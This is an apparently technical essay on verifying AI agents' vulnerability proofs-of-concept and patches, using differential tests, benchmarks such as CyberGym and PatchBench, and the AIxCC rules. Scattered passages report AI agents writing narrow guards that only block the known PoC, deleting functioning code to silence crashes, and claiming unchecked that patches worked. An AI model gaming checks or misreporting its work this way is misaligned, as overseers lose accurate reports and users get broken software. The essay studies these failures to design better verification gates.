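Level 1 is the main task, and published scores usually refer to it. In one example, according to the description, the image program GraphicsMagick does not check whether a certain block in an animation file is at least five bytes long. GPT-4.1 found the function that reads the block and built a file in which the block was empty. This caused no error because the unpatched code already skips empty blocks. It then put one byte in the block, and ASan reported a read past the end of a heap allocation. The official patch replaces the condition `length > 0` with `length >= 5`, so the patched build skips the one-byte block too.

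During the task, the agent can run its PoC only on the unpatched build. Its instructions are to stop once the program crashes, and it receives much the same signal whether it has triggered the right bug or the wrong one. The researchers use the patched build only when they score the result.

At level 0 the agent doesn't know which vulnerability the benchmark expects. It may find a real flaw and still fail because the patch fixes a different one. The 3.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-4.1 can find vulnerabilities, though it shows that the agent sometimes finds the same flaw as the fuzzer without help.

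### From 20% to more than 80%

Wang and colleagues report a best result of 17.9% on the full benchmark, for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 with high reasoning reached 22.0%, but only on a sample of 300 tasks. Scores have risen quickly since then. The figures for the later Claude models come from *CyberGym*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, and the figure for Microsoft's system MDASH comes from the wiki page *CyberGym Benchmark*.

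| System | Level 1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, on 300 tasks | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 83.1% |
| MDASH, May 2026 | 88.45% |

The security firm depthfirst reports in its post *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several unnamed companies now claim more than 90%. The rows aren't fully comparable. Wang and colleagues limited each agent to 100 steps and switched off extended reasoning in most runs. MDASH combines several models with specialized agents and automated PoC construction, so its score can't be attributed to any one model.

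Even so, an increase from under a fifth to more than four fifths is too large for such differences to explain. In 2025, requiring a PoC that passes a differential test would have eliminated most true findings along with the false ones, because agents could rarely build one. The requirement would now eliminate far fewer true findings for memory errors in C and C++ when the agent already has a description of the flaw.

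The remaining failures may be due as much to the benchmark as to the agents. depthfirst found failures caused by test harness limits, mismatched sanitizers and descriptions that disagreed with the patch, as well as PoCs that triggered a different bug. It concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may mean little. depthfirst sells security products and has built its own benchmark, which gives it a reason to call this one exhausted, but the causes it lists are what one would expect from the way this benchmark was built.

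A model may also have seen the answer during training, because many of these vulnerabilities and their PoCs are public. Wang and colleagues compared each model's results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of the earlier vulnerabilities and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the 5.6% comes from only eight successes in 142 tasks, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 11%. The comparison therefore found no evidence of memorization, but it could not rule out a fairly large effect. It will also be hard to repeat with newer models, since the most recent vulnerability in the benchmark dates from April 2025.

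Memorization affects how well a score measures an agent's skill, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the vulnerability exists, because a PoC copied from a public bug report makes the unpatched program fail just as an original one does.

### Crashes that remain after the patch

Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 PoCs that crashed the patched build. These all count as failures under the benchmark's rule, but the researchers investigated them and showed that simply rejecting such PoCs can hide a lot of information.

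Of the 759 PoCs, 35 still caused a crash when run on the latest versions of the programs. Removing duplicates and tracing the causes by hand left nine zero-days, vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. The agents had triggered them while trying to reproduce known flaws. These zero-days had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

They then looked for incomplete patches. A program compared the sanitizer report from each of these crashes with the report that the known PoC had produced in the unpatched build, and a person examined the pairs that looked most alike. In 18 cases the two crashes had the same cause, which meant that the patch had not fully fixed the vulnerability. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different counts for both groups, but its abstract agrees with its detailed analysis.)

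One incomplete patch was in GDAL, a library for geographic data. GDAL uses another library to read JPEG images and must supply it with functions to call when an image is corrupt. GDAL had left some of these out, so a corrupt image could make the program call a function that did not exist. The maintainers needed three commits to fix this, but the benchmark had treated the first as the complete fix. An agent produced a PoC that still crashed the program at the same place after that first commit. The agent had done what the task asked, but the differential test rejected its PoC because the patched build was still vulnerable. Wang and colleagues have since replaced the patched build in all 18 cases with the first version that fixes the vulnerability completely.

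The binary search makes this kind of error likely because it stops at the first commit where one particular input no longer triggers the vulnerability, and that commit may be only a partial fix. Agents then write different inputs for the same vulnerability, some of which still trigger it after the partial fix.

An earlier version of the benchmark gives a rough idea of how many crashes in an unpatched build come from something other than the target. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counted any crash of the patched build as a second kind of success and reported the two kinds separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the target in 11.9% of tasks and crashed the patched build in another 2.2%, so about one in six of its successes involved a fault that the patch had not removed. For GPT-4.1 the share was about one in eight.

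A system that explores more of the program may have a higher share. Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, built an agent called PAGENT and tested it on 203 CyberGym vulnerabilities from ten projects. PAGENT receives a location in the source code, along with the results of a program that first analyses the code to find which chain of function calls leads there and what condition an attacker would have to violate. When a PoC fails to cause a crash, the agent receives a report of which parts of the program the PoC reached. Using DeepSeek V3.2, PAGENT crashed the unpatched build in 130 of the 203 tasks, while an agent running GPT-5 did so in 56.

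Thirty-two of PAGENT's PoCs also crashed the patched build. Desai and colleagues say the patch may be incomplete, or the PoC may have triggered a different vulnerability that the patch was not meant to fix. They think the reports of which code was reached are the main reason for the high number. An agent that tries to cover as much code as possible on the way to its target will run unrelated code and may trigger a bug there. Some of the 32 crashes could also come from errors in the test harness, a possibility Desai and colleagues do not discuss.

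These crashes may inflate PAGENT's success rate of about 64%. Desai and colleagues count a PoC as successful if it crashes the unpatched build, and they checked the cause by hand only when the program ended with an unusual error code. If all 32 crashes are among the 130 successes, only 98 successes would count under the CyberGym rule, or 48% of the tasks. That figure could be too low, because an incomplete patch may have left the right vulnerability in place in some of the 32 cases.

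A differential test gives strong evidence when it accepts a PoC. But rejecting every PoC that still crashes the patched build can lose correct solutions, as happened in the benchmark from Lee and colleagues. When both builds crash, someone should compare the two crashes before discarding the finding.

### When something else removes the fault

The differential test can also accept a PoC that does not demonstrate the reported vulnerability when the two builds differ in some other way that affects the PoC's result.

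Developers often make several changes in one commit. If the commit that adds the length check to `read_name` also stops `save_name` from reading before the start of the array, a message with an empty name will crash only the unpatched build, and that crash will count as proof of the overflow. The median CyberGym patch is small enough for a person to see what it does, but the largest one changes 3,456 lines in 40 files. When a fault disappears after a change of that size, there is little evidence of which edits removed it.

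The commit-message filter removes many such cases because it discards commits whose messages mention several fixes. It can't remove a commit that contains several fixes but mentions only one in its message.

Differences in how the two builds were compiled can have the same effect. ASan detects a stray write only if it lands in forbidden memory. Suppose a program writes to position 100 of a 16-byte array, and in the unpatched build that position lies in a guard zone. If the patch adds a large variable elsewhere in the function, the same position may fall inside that variable in the patched build. The program still writes outside its array, but ASan no longer reports it, so the patch appears to have fixed the flaw. A different compiler setting can also hide a fault, because an optimizing compiler may delete a read whose result the program never uses, along with the check on it.

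Building both versions with the same compiler, settings and libraries removes most of these differences, although the patch itself can still change the memory layout. Modern agents do not run on the old operating systems for which some of the programs were written, so Shi and colleagues moved the programs to a newer system and then confirmed that each known PoC still triggered the fault only in the unpatched build. A fault that appears only in some runs can also produce an accepted result by chance, so testers repeat the runs.

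A patched build that fails to start produces no sanitizer report either. A tester can guard against this by first sending it an ordinary message and checking that it responds normally. The tester can also record which lines the PoC reaches. If the patched `read_name` receives the 41-byte message and returns at the new length check, the tester has seen the patch stop the overflow. If the message never reaches `read_name`, something other than that check prevented the overflow.

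### A small dataset with hand-picked patches

In contrast to CyberGym, the Proof-of-Patch dataset contains only 23 vulnerabilities, but people selected every patch by hand. The vulnerabilities come from smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control digital money. In *Patches as Correctness Oracles in Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Andersson and her colleagues (2026) use the dataset to evaluate PoCo, an agent that writes PoCs for such flaws.

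In a smart contract audit, a PoC is a test that sets up a situation, carries out the attack and asserts a result, such as a changed balance. Because the agent writes the assertion, it could assert something that is always true, and the test would pass without demonstrating anything. Running the test on the patched contract exposes this, because an assertion that is always true passes there too. PoCo never sees the patch while it works, and its PoCs count as correct only if they pass on the vulnerable contract and fail on the patched one. By that standard, PoCo succeeded in 17 of the 23 cases, at a cost of at most three dollars each.

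The same comparison helps when an oracle checks only for a symptom. Andersson gives the example of a flaw in JavaScript programs that lets an attacker add a property to an object that all other objects share. An oracle can check for the new property, but an agent can add it directly, without using the flaw. That trick would also work on the patched program, so a differential test would reject it.

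The researchers included a patch in the dataset only if it came from the project's own developers and they could separate the lines that fix the vulnerability from everything else. The patch for a contract called Cally adds one line, which checks that the address given for a token contains a program. The researchers excluded another vulnerability because the only related change added 1,630 lines and deleted 1,800. They also don't count a PoC as correct if its only failure against the patched contract is a compile error, which can happen when a patch renames a function.

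Even a minimal patch leaves one way for the differential test to accept a PoC wrongly. The patch may block an early step of an attack, and the PoC may go no further than that step. For example, a PoC for Cally could create a vault with an address that contains no program and then stop. The patched contract prevents this, so the test accepts the PoC, even though the PoC has not shown that anyone could lose money. Andersson and colleagues compared the accepted PoCs with ones written by professional auditors, where those existed, and found no such case. But they had at most 17 PoCs to check, so an error rate of several percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

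Selecting patches this carefully takes human work for every vulnerability and is possible only after someone has written a fix. Wang and colleagues had no fixes when they used agents to look for new vulnerabilities in the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5 caused 56. The researchers had to trace the causes of these 72 crashes by hand, and they found 25 distinct zero-days. With the nine that agents had found by accident, the total was 34.

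## What can serve as the control when no patch exists?

A zero-day has no patched build, so the standard differential test can't be run on new vulnerabilities, where an agent's claim most needs checking. The control can instead be an older build, another program written to the same specification, or a build patched by the agent, though each is weaker than a build with the developers' own fix.

### An older build

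Suppose `read_name` once set aside 256 bytes for the name. A length stored in one byte can't exceed 255, so the name always fitted and the function needed no length check. A developer later cut the array to 16 bytes to save memory. The 41-byte message crashes the current build but causes no fault in the build just before that change. The differential test now identifies the commit that introduced the fault instead of the one that removed it. A binary search through the project's history can find the commit that introduced it.

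The version of a program from before a flaw was introduced can serve as the control, which suits recent flaws. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities, had such a version available whenever it asked systems to examine a new change to a program.

Many flaws are as old as the function that contains them. If `read_name` always had a 16-byte array, the only older build without the overflow is one without `read_name`, and a clean run of that build shows nothing. The FFmpeg flaw that Anthropic's model found became exploitable in a 2010 rewrite, which changed too much code for a before-and-after comparison to show which part was responsible. Old versions can also be hard to rebuild. Shi and colleagues knew the fixing commits, but still lost about 15% of their remaining candidates when they rebuilt the versions on either side of the fix, for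 reasons such as a PoC that no longer behaved as expected.

### A second implementation

A tester could also send the message to a different program that reads the same format. If that program stores the 40-byte name and keeps running, the format probably allows long names. The right fix for `read_name` would then be a larger array, because a length check would reject valid messages. But the two programs share no code, so a clean run in one doesn't show which line of the other has the bug.

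Comparing two programs that implement the same specification is more useful for faults that don't cause a crash. If one program accepts a security certificate and the other rejects it, either at least one of them has departed from the specification or the specification is ambiguous, and someone has to read it to find out which. Agreement between the programs is weak evidence that they are correct, since both sets of developers may have made the same mistake.

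### A patch written by the agent

The agent can also make the control itself by proposing a small change that should remove the cause of the fault. The tester applies the change to a clean copy of the code, compiles it with the same settings as the original, and runs the PoC on both builds.

For `read_name`, the agent claims that nothing compares the declared length with the array's size, so it adds `if (n > sizeof name) return -1;` before the copy. The 41-byte message now causes a fault only in the original build. Because the new line affects only names longer than 16 bytes, the result supports both the agent's claim that the fault exists and its explanation of the cause.

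Adding `if (n == 40) return -1;` gives the same differential result, but it blocks only the length that the PoC uses. Every other length from 17 to 255 still overruns the array. The table compares four lines the agent might add.

| Line added before the copy | 40-byte name (the PoC) | 17-byte name | 12-byte name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if (n == 40) return -1;` | No fault | Fault | Saved |
| `if (n > 32) return -1;` | No fault | Fault | Saved |
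| `if (n > 8) return -1;` | No fault | No fault | Wrongly rejected |
| `if (n > sizeof name) return -1;` | No fault | No fault | Saved |

All four lines pass with the PoC. The patches that are too narrow fail on the 17-byte name, a variant input that triggers the same flaw in a slightly different way. The 12-byte name is a functional test, meaning an ordinary message with a known correct result, and it reveals the patch that blocks too much.

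A bad patch can pass all three. The line `if (n > sizeof name) n = sizeof name;` prevents the overflow and saves ordinary names correctly, but it cuts a 40-letter name to its first 16 letters and still reports success. If the program identifies people by name, it could confuse two people whose names start with the same 16 letters. Only someone who knows what the program should do with a long name can judge whether this patch is acceptable.

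Developers often record such knowledge in a test they add with their fix. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) give an example from PHP in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*. PHP's `range` function makes a list of values, and a mistaken type check caused it to treat a number as text, so `range(9.9, '0')` crashed. The developers corrected the check. An automated repair tool instead made the function return an error at that point unless both arguments were text. This stopped the crash and passed all of PHP's existing tests, but it would fail the developers' new test, which expects ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9.

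Some patches fail because they are in the wrong place. To find the root cause, a reviewer traces a bad value back to where the program created it, which may be far from the crash. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes such a case in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language that compiles a script into instructions and then runs them. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into one array, but in one situation it used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. The code that runs the instructions then read an ordinary value as if it were the address of an array.

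The developers corrected the limit in the compiler, while the agent added a check at the point of the crash that the value was an array. The agent's check stopped the PoC, but a similar assignment to an array instead of a string still caused an invalid read. When the first argument was an array, the check let it through, and the program treated it as the whole argument list and silently computed a wrong result.

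### PatchBench

Shen and colleagues built the benchmark PatchBench, which they published in September 2026, to measure how often agents write patches like this. It contains 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, based on vulnerabilities in the ARVO dataset. They kept only vulnerabilities that the developers had fixed outside the functions on the crash's stack trace. They also compared *F*<sub>p</sub>, the functions on the call stack when the program first reaches the code that the developers patched, with *F*<sub>c</sub>, the functions on the stack at the crash, and required

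|*F*<sub>p</sub> ∩ *F*<sub>c</sub>| / |*F*<sub>p</sub> ∪ *F*<sub>c</sub>| ≤ 1/2.

An agent therefore can't find the right place for the fix just by reading the crash report.

Shen and colleagues were also concerned that agents might be reproducing memorized fixes, because about a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' published ones. To reduce this, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its project, restructured the surrounding code and wrote a reference patch by hand. The share of near-copies fell almost to zero. This makes their benchmark a better guide to performance on zero-days, which have no published fix to remember.

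To produce test inputs, they ran two kinds of fuzzer for ten minutes each and sorted the results with a differential test. Inputs that crash the unpatched build but not the reference-patched build are variants of the PoC, and inputs that crash neither are benign. The fuzzer that starts from the PoC and gradually departs from its path found a median of 33 new variants per vulnerability, against four for ordinary fuzzing. An agent solves a task only if its patch:

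- stops the PoC and all its variants;
- causes no sanitizer errors on benign inputs;
- produces the same output as the reference patch on benign inputs;
- passes every unit test that the reference patch passes.

The table shows results for seven of the 11 agents.

| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Stops all variants | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
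| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Across all 11 agents, patches stopped the original PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%, so checking the PoC alone overstates the success rate by a factor of 1.83. The leading three agents almost always pass the PoC check but leave about two in five tasks unsolved. The check also ranks agents badly, placing GPT-5 fourth when it is eighth by tasks solved. Atlantis, one of the top three systems in AIxCC, could spend $20 per task while most agents could spend $5, so its score isn't directly comparable. Higher limits would probably not have helped much, because raising Codex's from $5 to $25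 increased its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check, and 41 of them were incomplete guards near the crash. Some agents deleted the code that crashed. Buttercup, another AIxCC system, stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by removing the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. The sanitizer reports no error after such a patch because the faulty code is gone, along with the feature it provided.

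The 1.83 figure probably overstates the problem for vulnerabilities in general, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the fix lies away from the crash. Comparing outputs with a single reference patch could also reject a good patch that behaves differently. To check for this, they read all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, and none fixed the vulnerability. But about 7% of the Codex and Atlantis patches that passed every check left part of the root cause in place.

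Studies that selected vulnerabilities differently found a similar problem:

- Yu and colleagues tested three repair systems on 209 bugs. More than 40% of the patches that passed the PoC and the existing tests failed the developers' new tests.
- Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a manual review of 630 patches for 63 AIxCC crashes. Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed automated checks were wrong, depending on the agent.
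- Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in about 90% of 112 bugs but passed the maintainers' tests in only 61%.

Even with a leading agent, then, between a fifth and two fifths of the patches that stop the crash are likely to be wrong. The maintainers' tests aren't perfect either. Help Net Security describes a correct fix that counted as a failure because the agent had added its own test, which clashed with the maintainers' test file.

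### The 1Password study

1Password published much worse results in August 2026, in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*. Its research unit asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to patch six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including Copy Fail in the Linux kernel. Only 26.0% of the patches fixed the vulnerability without other harm. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour, and 53.9% left it in place, added a new one, or both.

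In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet generated 6,480 patches and excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix. The remaining 6,080 are repeated attempts at only six problems, and success varied widely between problems, so they provide less evidence than 6,080 independent samples would. The researchers chose vulnerabilities whose fixes involve several files, functions or code paths. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information. When prompts contained only correct information, 31% of the patches were clean fixes.

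The grading is a bigger problem, because the two models graded their own patches and each other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a polemical blog post that cites the paper's figures, points out that the automatic grades agreed with human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. The graders also used the maintainers' fix as the correct answer, but the Copy Fail fix contained an error that the maintainers corrected one commit later. Of 783 Copy Fail patches, 248 reproduced the error, and the graders caught 24 of those. 1Password accepts that its limits on the models may have held them back, and has since updated the paper.

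The 26% is not a usable estimate of how often models patch correctly, because it is based on only six vulnerabilities and unreliable grades. The individual patches are more informative. In Spring AI, a Java library, attackers could send text to a component that runs it as code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the text, but the right fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. Their patches may stop the PoC but still let a different input exploit the component.

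### When one agent finds, proves and patches

CyberGym-E2E, from Shi and colleagues, tests whether an agent can find a vulnerability, write a PoC and patch the code, given a project's code and build tools but no description of a flaw. The evaluation applies four checks in order. The table gives the share of the 920 tasks that passed each check and all earlier ones.

| Model | PoC crashes the unpatched build | Agent's patch stops the crash | Project's tests pass | Patch also stops the known PoC |
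|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 44.3% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 39.5% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66.3% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The first two checks together form a differential test, with the agent's own patch as the control. Nearly every PoC that crashes the program also passes this test (97% for GPT-5.4), so the patch filters out almost none of the PoCs that passed the crash check. The project's tests remove very few more.

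Unlike the others, the last check uses a PoC that the agent never saw. About two thirds of GPT-5.4's otherwise successful patches fail it. Shi and colleagues still count these as successes because the agent has usually found a different vulnerability from the one on record. Some of the failing patches could instead be narrow fixes for the recorded vulnerability, and the check can't distinguish the two cases. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of patches only add a guard at the crash point, and these count as successes if they pass the tests.

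An agent that writes both the PoC and the patch controls both sides of the comparison. In failed attempts, some agents claimed, without checking, that their patch worked. Shi and colleagues therefore prevent the agent from editing the test files and run the checks themselves.

### Invariants

Another approach is to write invariants, which are conditions that must remain true in every build. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) wrote invariants for 25 real systems with 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Some are ordinary tests of the code. Others, which the agent never sees, check the running system, for example that the server still responds and the database still holds the right data.

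Invariants can confirm an attack without a patched build. If the agent's attack takes down the server or deletes protected data, the evaluation counts it as a success. But a broken invariant doesn't show which flaw was responsible, and an attack may break none of the chosen invariants. In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, one user could delete another user's project because the code never checked who owned it. Zhang and colleagues say their runtime invariants would have missed this. They confirmed the flaw by running the attack on a patched version, where the project survived.

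Invariants also help test a patch. The fix for Lunary adds a condition to the database command so that it deletes a project only if the project belongs to the user's organization. A patch that removed the whole feature would also stop the attack, but it should fail the tests of how users create and remove projects. The best agents passed 90% of the patching tasks within three attempts. However, each patch was tested against only one attack, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using several would give more confidence. PatchBench suggests that many of these patches would have failed against variants of the attack.

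### What the agent's own patch can show

A developer's fix provides a control and also shows that the developers judged the old behaviour to be wrong, whereas the agent's patch provides only a control. For example, the faulty test harness described earlier passes a 10-byte message to the correct version of `read_name` but gives its length as 17. The agent could make the crash disappear by adding `if (msg_len > 10) return -1;`. The finding would then pass the differential test, even though `read_name` had no fault and the patch makes it reject every message longer than 10 bytes. To rule this out, the tester still has to reproduce the crash in the real program.

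Once that is done, the agent's patch can strengthen the finding. It shows that the fault depends on the code the agent changed, and if the change is small and follows from the agent's explanation, it is good evidence for that explanation. If the patch later turns out to be incomplete, the finding still stands, because the original build still fails on the PoC.

None of this shows that the patch is safe to adopt. Variant inputs can expose a narrow patch, but a tester who finds none that do may not have searched in the right place. Checking for broken behaviour is harder still without a reference patch. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the outputs of the unpatched build and the agent's build on ordinary inputs. Matching outputs are reassuring only if the original program handled those inputs correctly. The original mruby mishandled some of them, and a correct patch would have changed some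 of the results.

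## How does a test become a limit on what an agent may report?

A test limits what an agent may report only if there is a reporting gate, a rule that no finding can leave the system without passing the test. The gate requires a separate program that receives each finding, runs the test and decides where the finding goes next. Telling the agent in its prompt to test its findings isn't enough, because the agent can skip the test or misread the result.

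For the unpatched `read_name`, a gate could work like this:

1. The agent submits a claim and a PoC. It states which version of the code is vulnerable and that a long name overruns the array `name`. The PoC is the 41-byte message.
2. A separate process, the verifier, downloads that version from the project's own repository and compiles it with ASan. It takes nothing from the agent's machine except the claim and the PoC.
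3. The verifier starts the server and sends the message to its network port, as it does for every finding about this server.
4. It repeats the run and keeps the sanitizer report from each attempt.
5. It compares the stack trace with those of earlier findings to remove duplicates.
6. It releases the finding to a person, returns it to the agent with the test results, or discards it.

An outsider can reach `read_name` only through the network, so the fixed entry point in step 3 prevents the agent from crashing the function by calling it directly with a false message length. The verifier also has to distinguish a PoC that ran without causing a fault from one that never ran. If a library is missing or the build fails, the PoC has not tested the claim, so the verifier should return the finding rather than discard it.

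### Repeats and duplicates

Some faults appear only occasionally, for example because they depend on which of two threads reaches a piece of memory first. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, while 20 independent runs have a 12% chance of all missing it. The organizers of the AIxCC final ran each PoC 100 times by default. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of that final, describes a flaw in systemd, the Linux service manager, that caused a crash only on the second execution. Competing systems that checked their PoCs with a single run discarded valid ones.

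Removing duplicates requires a decision about how much of each stack trace to compare. The proxy program shadowsocks-libev had five overflows on different lines of one long function. Systems that compared only function names could not tell them apart. Comparing whole traces line by line counts one bug as several when a program can reach it by different routes, because each route leaves a different trace. The AIxCC organizers therefore also used the patches they had written for the vulnerabilities they planted. If one small patch stops two PoCs, both probably trigger the same vulnerability.

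### Why the agent must not control the gate

A crash is evidence about the published program only if that program is the one that ran. An agent that supplies its own build may have changed the code, possibly without meaning to affect the result. For instance, Anthropic's agents may add debugging code to help them search a project, and a leftover change could alter the memory layout or remove a check. Rebuilding from the original source rules out such changes.

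The oracle needs the same protection, since whoever controls it decides what counts as a fault. The oracle includes the compiler settings, the entry point and, where no sanitizer applies, the condition that the PoC asserts. In the AIxCC final, a system submitted its PoC as raw bytes, along with the name of a test harness and build settings that the organizers allowed, and could not argue that the PoC worked.

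An agent shouldn't judge its own findings. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) warns that an agent allowed to do so will confidently approve all of them. Agents have also passed checks without doing the task the checks were meant to measure. An agent can ignore a prompt instruction to leave the verifier alone, so file permissions or separate machines have to enforce the separation.

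### Hard gates, graded gates and penalties

A hard gate stops every finding that fails the test. People who receive the remaining findings can rely on them, but the gate also stops true findings that the agent could not reproduce.

A graded gate releases weaker findings with a label that describes the evidence. One label might mean that the fault occurs in the released program, another that it occurs only in a test harness, and a third that the agent has only a written argument. This keeps more of the true findings but gives reviewers more to check, and the labels help only if reviewers use them to decide what to read.

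The number of crashes an agent may report under a hard gate can depend heavily on the gate's threshold. In Anthropic's internal benchmark, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the crashes on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program executes next. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers, a handful in the next two and ten in the highest. A hard gate that accepts any crash would pass all of these without distinguishing their severity, while one that requires full control would pass only ten of about 600. A graded gate could release them all with their tiers attached.

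A third way to limit reports is to let a system submit anything but penalize it for wrong submissions. This works only if the submitter has something to lose and someone can later establish which submissions were wrong. A competition meets both conditions. An open-source project that receives free reports from strangers usually can't impose much of a penalty, and its maintainers still have to check each report to find out whether it is wrong.

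### The AIxCC rules

In the 2025 AIxCC final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on modified copies of real C and Java projects. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language model use.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) calls a PoC a proof of vulnerability. The PoC had to crash the program reliably through one of the supplied test harnesses, though the crash did not have to come from a sanitizer. The problem also had to be in the project's code, not just in the harness. A PoC that failed to reproduce counted as a wrong submission, but one that crashed the program because of a harness fault simply scored no points.

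Some challenges, called full scans, covered a whole project. In the others, called delta scans, a system received a base version and a proposed change, and a PoC counted only if the change made the crash possible. This is a differential test with the older build as the control. The vulnerable code could be older than the change, as in DARPA's example of a configuration change that switches on a feature with an existing flaw. A maintainer reviewing such a change would want to know about that flaw.

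A patch had to compile and pass the project's functional tests. It then had to stop every PoC for the vulnerability, including those from the organizers and the other teams. A narrow patch that blocked only the system's own PoC could fail, for the same reason that narrow patches fail in PatchBench. A system could also submit a patch without a PoC, and the patch would score if it fixed a vulnerability that another team or the organizers had demonstrated.

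A PoC was worth up to two points and a patch up to six. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline:

value = maximum value × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)).

A system could also declare that a certain PoC and patch belonged to the same vulnerability. A correct pairing, called a bundle, added half the combined value of the two, and a wrong one subtracted that amount. The organizers then multiplied the score for the challenge by an accuracy multiplier,

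*AM* = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones. Duplicate PoCs that reproduced counted as neither.

Suppose a challenge lasts 12 hours and a system submits a valid PoC after three. Nine hours remain, so the PoC earns 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 1.75 points. A valid patch after six hours earns 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) = 4.5 points. Pairing them correctly adds half their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375. The system has three accurate submissions. The table shows what happens if it also submits PoCs that do not reproduce.

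| Wrong submissions | *r* | Multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 9.38 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.996 | 9.34 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.938 | 8.79 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.684 | 6.41 |
| 27 | 10% | 0.344 | 3.22 |

The first mistake loses only 0.04 points, while a new valid PoC submitted just before the deadline earns one point. A system with no earlier mistakes on this challenge would therefore gain on average from submitting a PoC with even a 4% chance of being right. The penalty becomes serious only when wrong submissions far outnumber accurate ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers designed it this way to discourage spam without discouraging teams from trying new techniques.

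The competition's organizers awarded points only for crashes they had reproduced, and they penalized systems for submitting false PoCs. A false PoC could therefore never earn points, however lenient the penalty.

### What the final showed

The organizers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these when it announced the results, while Zhang and colleagues count 25. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 25%.

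Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the challenges under favourable conditions to see what the systems had added to fuzzing. It found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models, which could work out inputs that had to follow a complicated file format or pass a mathematical check. The gate tested these PoCs the same way as the fuzzer's, checking only whether the input caused a crash.

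Zhang and colleagues also report how much the multiplier cost each team. The table covers the five systems for which they give patch accuracy.

| System | Patch accuracy | Points lost to the multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 83.8% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | 79.2% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | 31.7% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | 23.3% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Artiphishell | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |

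The accuracy multiplier moved RoboDuck, built by the security firm Theori, from second place to third, which reduced its prize from $3 million to $1.5 million. RoboDuck lost only about 7% of its score, although fewer than a third of its patches were accurate. The multiplier applied to each challenge separately, and the inaccurate patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, so its scores on the others were unaffected. Some of those patches may have been redundant rather than wrong, because the rules also counted surplus patches as inaccurate. Even so, a maintainer would have had to look through about two unusable patches for every useful one.

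Accuracy also mattered less than keeping the system running. Atlantis was active throughout the final, while Buttercup and RoboDuck stopped working partway through. Artiphishell had the smallest penalty for inaccuracy but came fifth.

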